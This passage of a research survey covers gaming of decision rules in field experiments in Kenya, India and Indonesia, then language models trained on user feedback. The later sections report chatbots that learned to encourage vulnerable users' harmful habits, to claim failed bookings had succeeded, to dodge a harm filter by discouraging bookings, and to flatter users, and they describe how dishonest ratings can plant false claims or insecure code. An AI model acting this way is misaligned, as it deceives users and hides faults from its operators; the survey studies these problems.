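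Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much is lost in practice by following a randomly chosen rater, which is a strategyproof rule. They proved that this rule can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because this pattern didn't arise. However, they had to infer how much people cared from how consistently they chose, so they would have missed an intense minority that their chosen features failed to capture.

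They also propose limiting how much the system may harm any one person. In data from 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, this limit protected those whom the other methods harmed, though the average result was somewhat worse. But the limit gives extra weight to anyone who appears badly off, and the MaxMin-RLHF example shows that people can fake that.

Some of these conflicts disappear if the operator collects a relevant fact about each person instead of asking them to vote. A chatbot that knows students' family incomes can mention Pell Grants only to those who might qualify. This doesn't help when everyone has to live with the same decision, such as which food bank receives a donation.

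## Field experiments on gamed rules and on what communities report

Theories of gaming often assume that an operator knows how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, and in theories of voting, people may lie when it helps them. Field experiments can measure both how hard the change is and whether people lie. In Kenya, researchers paid people according to rules produced by machine learning and measured how much people gamed the rules. Experiments in India and Indonesia, which didn't involve an AI system, tested whether people know things about their neighbours that records leave out, and whether they report them honestly when money depends on the answer.

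### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. Lenders keep their rules for approving loans secret, but people can still work them out. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) cite a news report about a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. The researchers wanted to know whether a rule could stay accurate even if everybody knew it.

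The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded data such as when they made calls and which other apps they used. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from offering loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. The average reward was about $5, similar to a typical loan from a Kenyan phone app.

The researchers spent the first 19 weeks measuring costs. Participants used their phones as usual in some weeks, and in others the app offered them a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every call they received (a shilling was worth about one US cent). Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences between paid and ordinary weeks to the money.

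The researchers converted these differences into costs by assuming that each extra text or call is more trouble than the last, so that the *n*th extra one costs *n* times some amount *c*. Someone who earns *β* per text will then send *β*/*c* extra texts, at which point the next one costs as much as it earns. They estimated *c* at 0.035 shillings for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. Paying one shilling for each would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Receiving calls was harder to fake than making them, and getting texts from more people was harder still.

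People also differed in how easily they could game a rule, with someone at the 90th percentile of ability finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Those who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so most of the variation came from things the researchers hadn't measured.

The assumption that each further change in behaviour is harder than the last held up fairly well. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, although people responded less to penalties. Estimates for single behaviours were much less certain. In a simpler analysis, each extra shilling produced about 25 more texts, but the margin of error included zero.

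### Building gaming into the rule

In the last eight weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use resembled that of a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. It calculated the payment by multiplying each behaviour by a weight, adding up the results and adding a fixed sum *α*. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the weights. The standard method, called LASSO, looks for a simple rule that fits people's usual behaviour and assumes that they won't change it. The adjusted method chooses *α* and the weights *β* to minimise the average of

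(*y* − *α* − *β*′(*x* + *C*⁻¹*β*))².

Here *y* is the payment a person's real income would merit, *x* is their usual behaviour and *C* measures how hard it is for them to change it. The term *C*⁻¹*β* is the change in behaviour the rule would cause. As in Hardt and colleagues' game, the operator sets the rule first, allowing for how people will respond.

Gaming would not reduce accuracy if everyone did it equally. Suppose a rule pays one shilling per text. If everybody sends 20 extra texts, the operator can subtract 20 shillings from every payment without losing accuracy. But if half the people send 10 extra texts and the other half send 30, subtracting 20 leaves the first group's payments 10 shillings too low and the second group's 10 too high. Halving the weight to half a shilling per text shrinks these errors because people send half as many extra texts and each one adds half as much to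 the payment. The groups now send 5 and 15 extra texts, worth 2.5 and 7.5 shillings, so subtracting 5 leaves errors of only 2.5. But the rule also responds less to real differences between people.

The adjusted method weighs this loss against the gain for each behaviour. It may even put more weight on a behaviour that is easy to fake if the people it is meant to identify are also the best at faking it. For income, it produced the following rule.

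| Behaviour | Cost, *c* | Standard weight (shillings) | Adjusted weight (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Each call made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Both rules started from a fixed sum of about 300 shillings. The adjusted rule relied much less on texts than the unadjusted one did, but almost as much on calls, which are harder to fake.

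### What it cost to disclose the rule

The researchers randomly decided which rule applied to each participant and whether to reveal it. Some participants saw only the target and the maximum reward. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn by changing their behaviour. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the square root of the average squared error) across all targets, from about 3,900 weekly results.

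| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the adjusted rule's by 11%. An operator that switched from the secret standard rule to the disclosed adjusted rule would see error rise by 9.3%.

The adjusted rule's 9.3% advantage under disclosure was unlikely to be due to chance, but allowing for sampling error, it could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The estimates also changed as the researchers revised their analysis. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, a July 2023 version of the paper, put the rises at 17% and 6%.

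For income alone, the experiment couldn't distinguish the two rules, perhaps partly because people had little to gain. By the researchers' cost estimates, a typical person who knew the standard income rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call, which would earn them roughly five extra cents.

Secrecy did protect the standard rule, because people guessed badly. When they didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what it rewarded, whereas 75% went the way it rewarded when they did know it. But participants had little chance to learn a secret rule. The researchers never gave anyone a secret rule for a target after showing them a disclosed one for the same target. A real lender can't stop its customers from sharing what they learn, or from experimenting for months as the fraudster did.

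The cost model was more useful for avoiding fragile rules than for predicting how badly they would fail. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, which had an actual error of $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the adjusted rule was close. This suggests that an operator may not need very precise cost estimates. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to such offers. Their guesses matched the measured costs only loosely. In a simulation of the income rule, using the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did, but the guesses made almost no difference for a rule that predicted intelligence.

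The usual alternative is to retrain the standard rule whenever people adapt to it, but this did worse in simulations based on the measured costs. The retrained rule performed almost as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than if it had never been retrained.

### How far the Kenyan result applies

In a 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers acknowledge that they favoured targets for which the two methods produced noticeably different rules, a criterion that was not in their published plan. These targets were probably more sensitive to gaming than most, so the adjusted method might help less with other targets.

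Phone use also explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so the rules that targeted these traits would have been barely more accurate than paying everyone the same amount, even if nobody had gamed them. The experiment is better evidence about how rules deteriorate when people game them than about whether anyone should use phone records to judge people.

The experiment also tested only gaming, because making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. The researchers scored the rules by the operator's errors and left out the time participants spent on pointless calls and texts.

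Still, participants gave the operator information that its ordinary records lacked. Records from unpaid weeks showed which behaviours were associated with high income, but not which ones people would fake. The researchers found this out by paying people to change their behaviour.

### What neighbours in Amravati knew

A lender in a poor neighbourhood may have no useful records, because many small businesses keep no accounts. Owners also differ greatly in what they could do with more money. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) tested whether other business owners nearby could tell who would use the money well.

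The researchers worked with 1,345 households on the outskirts of Amravati, a city in western India. Each household ran at least one small business, such as a tailor's shop or food stall, with no more than $1,000 of capital and no permanent paid staff. The researchers put participants into groups of about five neighbors. Each participant privately ranked everyone in the group, including themselves, on measures such as income, profits and how much a $100 grant would increase each person's profits. The researchers then gave $100 to a third of participants, chosen at random.

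Because the winners were chosen at random, the researchers could check the rankings by comparing winners with losers at every level. On average, the grants earned a return of 9.4% a month. The people whom neighbours ranked in the top third accounted for most of this benefit, with a monthly return between 24% and 30%. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) couldn't rule out a return of zero for the middle and bottom thirds.

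Some of that return came from the owners' extra work. *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, reports that highly ranked owners worked about ten more hours a week after getting a grant and spent more of it on stock and equipment. The figures therefore overstate what the money alone achieved, though a lender may not mind whether its customers succeed through talent or longer hours.

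*Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (VoxDev, 2019) estimates that using the community rankings to choose who got grants would have more than tripled the business growth from those grants. The experiment did not test this directly. If every promising tailor in a neighbourhood got a grant, they might take customers from one another, and their neighbours would have a strong reason to distort the rankings.

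### Favouring friends and paying for accuracy

To find out how much people would distort the rankings, the researchers told half of the groups that the member with the highest average ranking would get extra tickets in the grant lottery, and told the other half that the rankings were only for research. According to J-PAL, the rankings were 30 to 34% less accurate when they could affect who got a grant, because people moved their friends and relatives up.

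The researchers tried two remedies, which they also assigned at random. One let group members see each other's rankings afterwards. The other paid people for accuracy, using a formula under which someone who reported their true beliefs would earn an average of 100 rupees more (about $1.70, or two-thirds of a day's wage).

Each remedy roughly doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake. When grants were at stake, letting people see the rankings had little effect, but paying for accuracy still more than doubled it. A small payment outweighed the wish to help a friend win $100, perhaps because one person's ranking only slightly changed the friend's chances. Such a payment might not work if a single report decided who got the money.

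The payments helped just as much when there were no grants to influence, so they must also have done more than counteract the temptation that the grants created. Without payment, people may have ranked their neighbours carelessly or favoured friends out of habit. Masetto and Ubfal's (2023) replication, *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, provides evidence for the second explanation, because people moved relatives and close friends up even without a reward for doing so. Men did this for both groups, but the evidence for women is clear only for close friends.

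According to J-PAL, the researchers estimate that collecting the rankings and paying for accuracy would add 40 rupees, or about 70 cents, to the cost of each loan, which is good value if the rankings are as informative as they appear.

### A coding error that changed the comparison

Neighbours' rankings are worth collecting only if they add to what a lender could learn from a form. To test this, Hussam and colleagues predicted each owner's return from facts such as age, education and household size, first without the rankings and then with them. In their published results for income, the owners who looked most promising without the rankings earned 13.6% a month from a grant, compared with 38% for those who looked most promising once the rankings were included.

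Masetto and Ubfal found that the code behind this comparison sorted owners by predicted profits when it should have used predicted income, and vice versa. The table shows monthly returns for the top third before and after the correction, calculated from the replication's coefficients and a grant of 6,000 rupees.

| Measure of success | Facts alone, as published | Facts and rankings, as published | Facts alone, corrected | Facts and rankings, corrected |
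|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 14% | 38% | 40% | 47% |
| Business profits | 29% | 35% | 26% | 38% |

The correction makes the facts look far more useful. Hussam and colleagues had concluded that rankings alone predicted income better than the facts did, while the facts predicted profits better. In the corrected results, the facts predict both better. VoxDev's article, written before the correction, said neighbours were much more effective than methods based on business characteristics. That claim no longer holds.

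Adding the rankings to the facts still gives the best predictions, and Masetto and Ubfal conclude that the main findings hold. But the gain is now about 7 percentage points for income and 12 for profits. The estimates behind these figures have standard errors of roughly 7 to 15 points, so the true gain could be much larger or close to zero.

The main result, that highly ranked owners earned much higher returns than average, didn't depend on the faulty code. It also held when Masetto and Ubfal treated extreme values differently and divided owners into quarters instead of thirds. However, the rankings distinguished the best owners from the middling ones more clearly among men than among women. Only about 40% of the owners were women, so part of this difference may be due to having less data on them. A lender that relied on the rankings could still overlook good female borrowers more often than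 good male ones.

### Choosing poor households in Indonesia

In Amravati, everyone could agree that a grant was well used if it raised income or profits. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues' 2012 paper *Targeting the Poor* describes an experiment on a harder case in 640 Indonesian villages. The government wanted to give poor households a one-off payment of about $3, and the researchers randomly assigned each village one of three ways to choose the recipients.

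The first method was a formula that predicted how much a household spent from things officials recorded, such as what the house was made of and whether the family owned a motorbike. In other villages, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The third method was a hybrid in which residents ranked the households and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

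The researchers checked the results against a separate survey of household spending, counting people as poor if they lived on less than $2 a day. The formula misclassified about 30% of households. The meetings and the hybrid misclassified about 3 percentage points more, a difference too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical programme. By this measure, adding the villagers' knowledge to the formula didn't improve it.

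To test whether capture by local leaders explained the errors, the researchers invited the whole village to some meetings and only its leaders to others. The leaders' meetings were no less accurate, and leaders' relatives were no more likely to get the money than under the formula. Fatigue seems to have contributed to the errors. Residents ranked the households in a random order, and their accuracy fell as the meeting went on.

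The main explanation was that villagers meant something different by poverty. For example, a survey of spending would treat two families that spend the same amount alike, but their neighbours might rank them differently if only one has an adult who could earn more. The villagers' rankings also matched households' own assessments of how poor they were more closely than the formula did. Villagers were more satisfied with the choices made at meetings than with the formula's.

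This makes the extra 3 points hard to interpret. They are mistakes if poverty simply means low spending, but some are corrections if villagers have a reasonable idea of poverty that the survey misses. On the tests for a corrective signal, the meetings did poorly on information but may have passed the goal test, because villagers expressed an aim that the formula didn't capture. We can't tell from satisfaction alone which definition is right, since people may also prefer a decision because they took part in it.

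Using a formula does not remove the opportunity to cheat either. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an early version of the Kenyan paper, cites another Indonesian experiment, in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. It also reports that local officials in Colombia learned the formula for deciding who qualified for benefits, then manipulated it on a scale equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

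### When knowledge comes with favouritism

People in Amravati favoured their friends and relatives, while leaders in the Indonesian villages apparently did not. Higher stakes in Amravati may explain the difference. A $100 grant was worth more than a month's profit to a typical business there, whereas the Indonesian payment was about $3. It is also easier to exaggerate a friend's business prospects than to tell a village meeting that a visibly well-off cousin is poor. Reporting in public can't fully explain the difference, because letting people see each other's rankings had little effect in Amravati when grants were at stake. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

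Favouritism most hurts people who have no relatives or close friends in their group. About two-thirds of the participants in Amravati named at least one. The rest would have been at a disadvantage if the rankings had decided who got the grants, however good their businesses were.

One possible solution is to ask people who know each other less well, provided they still know enough to be useful. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies are testing this in Ghana (*Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*, 2026). The government's enterprise agency gave owners of small firms four days of training in groups of 10 to 20. About seven months later, 333 of them attended sessions where they talked to five other owners for 20 minutes each and then ranked one another. Only about 14% of the pairs had known each other before the programme.

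Even so, the rankings reflected real differences in education, business size and profits. A one-place rise in someone's average ranking for education was associated with 1.14 more years of education. So an organisation may be able to create useful knowledge among near-strangers in a few days. But judging who is already successful is easier than judging who would benefit most from a grant, and the researchers don't yet have the follow-up data to test whether people can judge the latter. As of March 2026, they were still running an experiment comparing rankings that affect who gets support with rankings that don't.

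A lender using neighbours' rankings in an AI model could treat them as Björkegren and colleagues treated text messages, as informative but easy to fake. It could randomly vary how much the rankings count, measure how much people distort them in response, and set their weight accordingly. It would also have to lend to some people whom their neighbours ranked low, to find out when those rankings were wrong. None of these experiments combined the two approaches.

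Paying for accuracy would be harder in a case like Indonesia's, because someone must first decide what counts as accurate. Paying villagers to predict household spending might well have brought their rankings closer to the survey's, but it would also have given them a reason to set aside their own idea of who was poor.

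## Experiments and an incident with language models trained on user feedback

The business owners in Amravati knew that their rankings could decide who got a grant. Someone who taps the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is usually just reacting to it, but the developer may use that tap to train the next version that everyone uses. Experiments have shown how a chatbot trained this way can learn to game the people who rate it, and OpenAI had a milder form of this problem with ChatGPT in April 2025.

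### How a user's reaction becomes training data

Paid raters compare two answers using the developer's guidelines, while ordinary users see one answer and have no guidelines. Users know better than any paid rater what they wanted, but they seldom rate anything. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that people using Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one answer in a thousand.

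Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million past answers to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, with the same weight on helpfulness and safety in all three, as scored by reward models built on paid raters' judgments. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the second got 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third got 28% more.

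The chatbot did worse by the paid raters' standards. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and when hearts counted for too much, it kept ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, so a gushing goodbye was an easy way to earn one. This is gaming in the same sense as before, except that the AI system is gaming the people who judge it.

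The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to answers that refused a request, even when refusing was right. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score to offset this.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Other scores limited the influence of user feedback on Meta's chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained mainly on user ratings. Testing on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so the researchers used language models to simulate users. They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected problems.

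| Conversation | The user's situation | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encouraged it |
| Booking | Wants a flight or a table, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see | Claimed the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks and nudged the user towards it |
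| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The chatbot answered a fresh set of simulated users.
2. The model playing each user rated the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
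4. A training method called KTO made the chatbot more likely to answer as it had in the first group and less likely to answer as it had in the second, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour.

KTO suits user feedback because it needs only single ratings, not comparisons between two answers. The researchers repeated the rounds until ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medicine from work, and the trained chatbot praised the plan as clever. The researchers found the same pattern with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the chatbot's size.

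### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is plausible for the booking error, which nobody can see, but many people who ask for help with an addiction would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" ones, whose background notes suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and others whose notes suggested independence. Even when only 2% of these users were gameable, training produced a chatbot that encouraged the gameable users' harmful habits and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice.

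A made-up example shows why even a few gameable users can matter. Suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 4, while anyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8.

| How the chatbot answers | Average rating when 2% are gameable |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8.02 |

Training for high ratings favours the last approach. An operator who watched the average would see a slight improvement.

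The chatbot could tell the groups apart without notes about personality. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the harmful behaviour emerged even faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, so that only their replies distinguished them, the chatbot gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

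Paid raters can also be manipulated, but a chatbot in training usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge an answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

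They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could train on them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked well in every setting. In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on borderline ones that got through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Users will discover a lie about a booking when they arrive at the airport without a ticket, but they may never suspect that a remark about the weather covered up an error.

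Standard tests would not have revealed the harmful behaviour to the operator, because their prompts didn't resemble the conversations in which it occurred. On public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the harmful chatbots often scored about the same as before training, and the one trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Adding safety examples improved some benchmark scores but didn't fix the behaviour in therapy conversations, so it could have made the operator more confident in a chatbot that was still harmful.

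### What simulated users cannot show

These experiments show how training responds to a given pattern of ratings, but not how many real people rate that way. The researchers wrote the instructions that had some users reward harmful advice. They also made the booking tool fail every time and made risky choices turn out well for the user. They acknowledge that both of these conditions are unrealistic. They argue that the exact share of gameable users matters little if 2% is enough. But the 2% figure comes from users in therapy conversations, and the training had no separate score for safety or helpfulness. A commercial developer would normally use several scores, as Meta did, and most of its users would be asking about other things.

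Simulated users also can't come back a month later and regret the advice, or complain about it in public.

Real conversations support one part of the argument, that people sometimes reward answers that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

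The researchers usually couldn't see what people did next, so they measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. In a few cases, they could see that users had sent messages Claude drafted and later wrote that they regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have recorded that regret.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

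OpenAI initially thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that memory could add to it in some cases. Neither account includes an estimate of how much each change contributed, so the episode can't show that ratings alone would have caused the fault.

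Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests, but none of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

User approval therefore served both as a training target and as evidence that the training had worked. If people like flattery, a trial that measures what they like will make a flattering model look better. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

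The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot was fawning over them, and some showed that it could be dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

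Public complaints probably hastened this, though OpenAI doesn't separate their effect from that of its own monitoring. It says it watched early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanks everyone who had spoken up. On 30 April, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the fault a big story and said several journalists had already contacted him about it.

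So user feedback helped cause the fault and also helped reveal it within days. A thumbs-up showed that one answer had pleased one person at that moment, whereas people who complained had often noticed a pattern across many answers and could say what was wrong with it.

This worked partly because the flattery was so obvious and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A chatbot that misled only 2% of its users would attract fewer complaints, and those users might be the least likely to notice. Users may also complain mostly about what annoys them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users found flattery irritating rather than harmful, and that only about 0.26% of users worried that it gave people an inflated or distorted view of themselves.

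OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give long-term satisfaction more weight, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if users in a trial liked the model.

### Users who rate dishonestly

The users in these cases were giving their real reactions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who could only write prompts and rate the answers could use dishonest ratings to plant a false claim in a model. They trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of which dishonestly rewarded false statements about an invented animal. In multiple-choice tests, the model picked the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on which of two strategies the dishonest user followed. Its score on a general knowledge test barely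 changed.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them dishonest, it went back to its original answers. With 10,000 ratings, half of them dishonest, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Dishonest ratings had a stronger effect on code. With 200 dishonest ratings out of 2,000, the model wrote programs with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended tests, perhaps because it could already write such code and the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

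Adding honest ratings didn't offer much protection. In a test with false financial news, the untrained model chose the false headline 34% of the time. After training on 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that the ordinary ratings didn't cancel out the dishonest ones because the ordinary ones were about other subjects. That would also limit what strategyproof training can do, since taking a median doesn't help when only the campaigners have answered a question.

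These results come from small models and simulated ratings. With a second training method, the figure on the multiple-choice test was only about 11%, although the researchers describe that method's results as comparable. Commercial developers may also have filters that outsiders can't test. For instance, they could limit how many ratings they accept from one account, or check any topic on which a few accounts supply most of the ratings.

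Checking feedback for dishonesty would still miss users who sincerely like bad answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules.

### The person on the other side of an argument

Someone who asks a chatbot about an argument with their sister is a user. The sister is an affected person, but she can't rate the answer because she never sees it. If the chatbot wrongly says that the user wasn't at fault, the user may be pleased and the sister may wait longer for an apology.

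Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

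The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the people Reddit readers had blamed, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. Those who read the supportive reply were 21 to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got the supportive version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again. A developer that trained on those ratings would reward the version that left people less willing to make amends.

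The supportive replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. In their messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had received supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

The experiments with imagined conflicts give clearer evidence of harm, because independent readers had judged the user to be at fault. In the third experiment nobody knew who was to blame, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions shortly after the conversation and didn't contact the other people involved. They also compared support with criticism, so the results don't show how either differs from neutral advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides, and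 reports that the flattering chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time.

The chatbot has only the user's account of the conflict, and how the user tells it can change the response. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models often supported the user when a story about a teacher or a workplace was in the first person, but more often offered a detached reading or reversed their judgment when it was in the third person. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship.

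Making chatbots defend the absent person more often could harm users whose partners abuse them. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models with the most popular human replies to 11,565 posts. One poster's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top human reply called this abuse and told her to leave, while a model suggested an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel. A rule that simply rewarded disagreement with the user could make answers like the model's more common.

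### Better ways to ask

Written feedback can give an operator much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked two models to improve the answer with and without seeing the objection. They also ran tests on answers in which they had planted errors, using feedback written by a model.

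| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real objections, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real objections, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% |

The figures for planted errors are more reliable than those for real objections. An AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed closely with human checkers on the planted errors but only weakly on the real objections. In addition, "fixed" for a real objection meant that the new answer did what the user had asked, which doesn't prove that the user was right. The researchers had already excluded about half of the objections because they seemed to reflect personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

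An operator could easily overlook the benefit. In cases where only the answer revised with feedback had fixed a real problem, an AI judge comparing the two versions preferred that answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small model. The experiment revised individual answers and didn't retrain either model, so it shows that users' comments contain useful information, but not that training a chatbot on them would improve it.

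Asking for detailed corrections can also change how people see a system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to check software that found objects in photographs. Those who corrected the software's boxes thought it less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, although it was equally accurate for both groups. The effect disappeared in a more subjective task, choosing which words best showed a text's topic. In that task, everyone thought the software was improving, although it wasn't. Operators therefore can't treat users' belief that a system has improved as evidence that their feedback improved it.

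Frik and colleagues studied feedback forms in a joint project between academic researchers and eBay. They inspected 40 popular products with generative AI, eight of which had no way to give feedback on the AI. They also asked 24 eBay staff to assess some existing forms, then tested a new design with 13 eBay users.

People readily used the thumbs buttons for an unhelpful answer. When the researchers asked them to report a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a "report" link or customer support. Many existing forms had no option for bias or harm, or hid it behind other menus. An operator could therefore receive few reports of harm only because users didn't know where to make them.

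Most participants liked a short list of common problems with a box for details. They thought the list would help the company send a comment to the right team, and the text would explain what had gone wrong. Eight options seemed manageable, but most people didn't realise they could choose more than one. Some thought a box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the list.

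The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which models learned best from a combination of several kinds of feedback, which gives some reason to expect such a form to help. Their own tests measured whether people could use the form and liked it, but not whether eBay's AI got better. All 13 participants were eBay customers who tried a prototype with an imaginary complaint, and some doubted that anyone at a company would read a real one.

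## Appeal records from health insurance and social media

People who appeal a decision usually have something to lose, unlike the customers who tested eBay's feedback form. American health insurers and Europe's largest online platforms have to publish how many appeals succeed, so there are records of millions of cases. Operators reverse a large share of contested decisions. It is much harder to tell how many uncontested decisions are wrong, or whether a successful appeal helps anyone except the person who made it.

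### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

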